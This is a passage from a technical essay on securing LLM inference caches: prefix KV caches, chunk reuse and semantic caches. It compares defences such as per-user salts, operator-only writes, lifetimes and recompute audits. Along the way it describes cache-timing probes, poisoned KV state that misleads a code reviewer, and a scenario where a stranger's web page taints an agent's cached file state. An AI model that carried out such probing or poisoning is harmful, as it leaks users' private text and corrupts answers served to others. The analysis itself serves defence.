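vLLM's documentation promises protection "without compromising performance". That is true of computing the salt, but not of the hits that users lose. Pennas and colleagues simulated ten users who sent 100 requests each. When users repeated only their own earlier text, separate caches cost nothing. When all the repetition was between users, separate caches produced no hits at all. Over the range of workloads, the researchers' own scheme, which restricts only suspicious sharing, got up to 70% more reuse than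 full separation and up to 30% lower latency.

Coding agents mostly reread their own sessions, so they should lose little when each user has a separate salt. A public chatbot with a long system prompt and short conversations loses a lot, because the system prompt is most of what the cache could save. The chatbot also needs more memory, since it must store a copy of the system prompt for each user. At the 270 kilobytes per token that Nixon and colleagues give for MiniMax-M2.5, a 2,000-token system prompt occupies about 540 megabytes, so a thousand users would need 540 gigabytes.

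Addagada proposes sharing the system prompt and applying the salt only from the first block that contains a user's own text. With 2,000 shared tokens in a 2,119-token prompt, this would keep an estimated 93% of the time saved by full sharing. With 1,500 shared tokens, it would keep 63%. Both estimates are extrapolated from measured response times. vLLM can't yet start applying a salt partway through a prompt.

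This compromise works well against probing, since the shared part contains nothing private to any user, but poorly against poisoning. Wu, Ying and colleagues attacked the shared part when they replaced a block of a system prompt. The scheme of Pennas and colleagues has the same gap. It stops strangers from reusing anything beyond the point where their prompts diverge, but a poisoned block in a common system prompt comes before that point.

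Other defences let everyone share the cache and try to hide the hits, for example by delaying fast responses. They don't affect poisoning either, since a user who receives a wrong entry late still receives it. They may not even protect privacy. Sun and Xiao queued their own short requests behind a probe and observed whether those requests finished early. On one vLLM server running at up to half its capacity, a single probe was almost always enough to tell whether a text of 256 tokens or more was in the cache.

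A semantic cache needs separate stores instead of salts, and one store per customer company seems reasonable. Colleagues ask similar questions often enough to produce some hits, and people outside the company can't plant an answer in its store.

### Attackers inside the group

Giving each group its own cache doesn't help if the attacker belongs to the group. A public chatbot's group includes everyone, and a company's includes disgruntled employees and anyone who has stolen an employee's password.

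Even a cache for a single person can contain an attacker's entries. The attacker who fooled the code reviewer submitted both colliding files, so a separate salt for each submitter would still have put both in the same cache.

Agents make this worse because they read text from strangers on their users' behalf. Suppose Ben's agent opens a web page that Carla wrote and then a file from Ben's project. If the service uses position-independent reuse and stores state from ordinary requests, it stores the file's state under the file's hash, even though that state also reflects Carla's page. In Ben's next session, the agent may read the file without the page and still receive the altered state. Carla doesn't need an account because Ben's request writes the entry. No published attack has taken this route, but HijackKV only requires the attacker's text to come before the chunk when the service stores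 the chunk's state.

### Authenticate writers and values

A signature protects a DNS record because the record has an owner who is entitled to set its contents, and anyone can check that the owner signed it. GitHub's rule for build caches similarly relies on the platform knowing who triggered each job.

KV state has no such owner. The model determines the state for a given sentence, so no customer is entitled to choose it, and every customer's prompt legitimately causes writes. The service can still tag its own blocks, which is worth doing when they leave the server.

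But the tag is valid for any value the service's own model produced, including HijackKV's poisoned state and planted answers in a semantic cache. TanStack's malicious packages carried valid provenance for the same reason.

Controlling who may write entries is more useful than signing them. GitHub's June 2026 rule carries over directly to shared chunks, with the operator's own runs writing the entries and ordinary requests only reading them. A semantic cache can work the same way if staff approve a set of questions and answers that users can only read. Both arrangements lose cache hits on anything the operator didn't foresee, so they suit a help desk with fifty common questions better than a general assistant.

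For exact prefixes, the operator could allow only its own requests to write cache entries for the shared system prompt, and salt the cache keys for the rest of each prompt by user. That would close the gap in Addagada's compromise. The server would have to distinguish the operator's requests from everyone else's, and recompute the system prompt for a user whenever the operator's copy was missing.

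### Limit lifetimes and purge

Expiry works on the web because the origin can always produce a correct replacement. Each expiry also gives an attacker a new chance to write first, which is why DNS operators took some comfort in long lifetimes before Kaminsky's attack.

The railway's timetable shows how these effects balance. Carla sends one request a second against about 17 honest ones, so she wins the race after an expiry about one time in eighteen. If she tries at every expiry, the lifetime changes how her successes are spread over the day but not how much of the day she controls:

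| Lifetime of an entry | Expiries per day | Chance that Carla wins at least once in a day | Length of each success | Average poisoned time per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 144 | Over 99.9% | 10 minutes | 80 minutes |
| 1 hour | 24 | 75% | 1 hour | 80 minutes |
| 24 hours | 1 | 6% | 24 hours | 80 minutes |

Short lifetimes help against an attacker who tries once, or whom the operator soon notices and blocks. They also force a persistent attacker to keep sending requests, which may reveal the attack. Against a patient attacker who goes unnoticed, they don't help on average, and they make the origin do more work. The operator gains more by making the race harder to win.

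A prefix cache with SHA-256 keys and sound serialisation has no such race, because an attacker's entry is as valid as anyone else's. Lifetimes still matter there when state changes after the write, for example through a flipped bit. Many caches restart a block's lifetime at each use, so the busiest blocks, where damage would do the most harm, may never expire. Google avoids this by deleting every entry within 24 hours of the write, however often it is used, and recomputing a system prompt once a day takes very little work.

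In caches that still have a race, the operator has an advantage over the attacker because it decides what the next prompt will say. Wu, Ying and colleagues could prepare their attack because the only change to the prompt at midnight was the date, which they could predict. A random word near the start of each day's system prompt would make every later key unpredictable. The operator can also write to the cache first. OpenAI and Anthropic both let customers load a prompt into the cache before any user arrives, a feature meant to make the first answer faster.

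Purging a model cache is harder than purging a web cache, where an owner can delete a page by its address. OpenAI offers no way to clear its cache manually. In a prefix cache, however, changing a token early in the prompt can substitute for purging, because every later block gets a new key. The old entries stay in memory until they expire, but no request reaches them. An operator who runs vLLM can do the same by changing the salts. Google lets customers turn off caching for a project, and then keeps no cached data. All of these methods discard good entries along with bad ones, and users wait longer until the cache refills.

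Bad entries in a semantic cache are hard to find. An attacker may have planted hundreds of variants, and deleting the one that a user complained about leaves the others. The cache should record which account caused each write, so that the operator can delete everything from that account. Stored chunks need the same record, and the operator also has to delete any prefix entries that the service built from them, since those may carry the poison under different keys.

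### Recompute and compare

An administrator who suspects that a cached web page is poisoned can open it and see the wrong link. People can't read KV state this way, and the text that belongs to a poisoned entry may be clean. OpenAI and Anthropic don't keep the prompt's text with the state. A filter that reads prompts or documents therefore can't establish that a stored entry is sound.

Neural state has the advantage that the service can recompute it. A web page may legitimately differ from its cached copy because the origin has updated it, but the same model and tokens should give the same state apart from rounding. The service can therefore pick some hits at random, recompute the state from the requester's tokens and compare it with what the cache returned. If Ben's genuine system prompt has hit Carla's colliding block, the two states won't match, whereas a checksum would not detect the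 error.

If the service audits a random share s of hits, the chance that n poisoned hits all escape is (1 − s)ⁿ. At a 1% audit rate, it takes about 300 poisoned hits to have a 95% chance of catching at least one. A popular system prompt can easily get that many hits, but an attacker may need only one to get a malicious file past a reviewer. Random audits are therefore useful against widespread poisoning but offer little protection against a single targeted use.

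Auditing cached tokens can also take more computation than the percentage audited suggests. In TraceLab's coding sessions, the cache supplied 95.7% of input tokens, so the model processed only 4.3% afresh. Auditing 1% of the cached tokens would add almost another 1% of the total, increasing the work of reading prompts by more than a fifth. It would take less computation to check each entry once, when someone other than its writer first hits it, and to recheck long-lived entries from time to time. The work would then grow with the number of shared entries instead of the number of hits. The user whose request triggers a check would have to wait for the result or receive an answer that might be wrong.

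The comparison needs a tolerance for rounding, so it might miss the smallest bit flips. For position-independent reuse, it works only if the service stores plain state, meaning the state produced by running a chunk alone. A fresh run of the chunk alone should then reproduce the stored entry. A mismatch with the chunk's state in Ben's prompt proves nothing, because that state is supposed to differ from the stored one.

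This method helps semantic caches least. The model words its answers differently each time, so another program has to check whether two answers agree, and it makes the same kinds of errors as other validity checks. Customers of a commercial service have a similar problem because they can compare only the answers, not the stored state, and OpenAI notes that identical requests may produce different outputs.

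### Old mistakes or a new problem

One can argue that model caches merely repeat mistakes that web and DNS operators made years ago. The picture hash that dropped width and height resembles the cache keys that joined their parts without marking where each one ended. The text before a reused chunk is an unkeyed input, like X-Forwarded-Host. Python's predictable hash let an attacker compute in advance a number that was supposed to be hard to guess, as BIND's generator did. The fixes were old too: a cryptographic hash, a complete serialisation and a separate namespace. On this view, developers need to learn the existing theory of cache security and apply it before they release a cache, and the field needs no new theory.

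Wu, Ying and colleagues disagree, and write that the root causes "differ substantially" from those of web and DNS poisoning. Their own prefix and picture attacks are weak evidence for this, since ordinary repairs stopped them. Semantic caches are much better evidence. A web owner who finds a missing input can fix the flaw by adding it to the key, but a semantic cache already puts the whole question into the embedding, and nobody can state which differences between two questions change the answer. An attacker can search for wording that exploits this, and each improvement in the embedding model changes the search without ending it. Web caches with loosened keys are only loosely similar, because a web owner can test a rule such as "ignore `utm_content`" and, with enough care, get it right.

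The evidence supports applying web and DNS defences to exact prefix caches, where a known repair has closed every published collision. It mostly supports applying them to position-independent reuse too, where removing the influence of an input missing from the cache key works as it does on the web. Semantic caches match questions by similarity, which creates a new problem, so their operators are left with older rules that don't depend on the key, such as letting only trusted staff write to the cache or limiting it to one company. Either rule makes a cache safer however badly it matches questions, but it can still return a legitimate answer to the wrong question.

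The table gives the verdict for each rule:

| Rule | What makes it work on the web or in DNS | Exact prefix cache | Position-independent reuse | Semantic cache | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key every input that matters | The owner can list the inputs | Yes | No, it would end the reuse | Only for inputs compared exactly | Milliseconds of hashing; fewer semantic hits |
| Don't store what other inputs shaped | The owner can recognise or remove their influence | Automatic with a complete key | Yes, and essential | For context around the question, not steering text inside it | Processing new chunks twice; few hits in long chats |
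| Separate by trust group | The cache knows whom it serves, and groups share little | Yes, with a salt | Yes, with a salt | Yes, with separate stores | Loses hits between groups; no help against insiders |
| Authenticate writers and values | Values have owners | For state that leaves the server | Yes, if only the operator writes | Yes, if staff approve answers | No reuse of unforeseen text |
| Limit lifetime and purge | The origin can supply a good copy | Useful against altered state | Partly, because expiry reopens the race | Partly, and the cache must record writers | Recomputation; new chances to write first |
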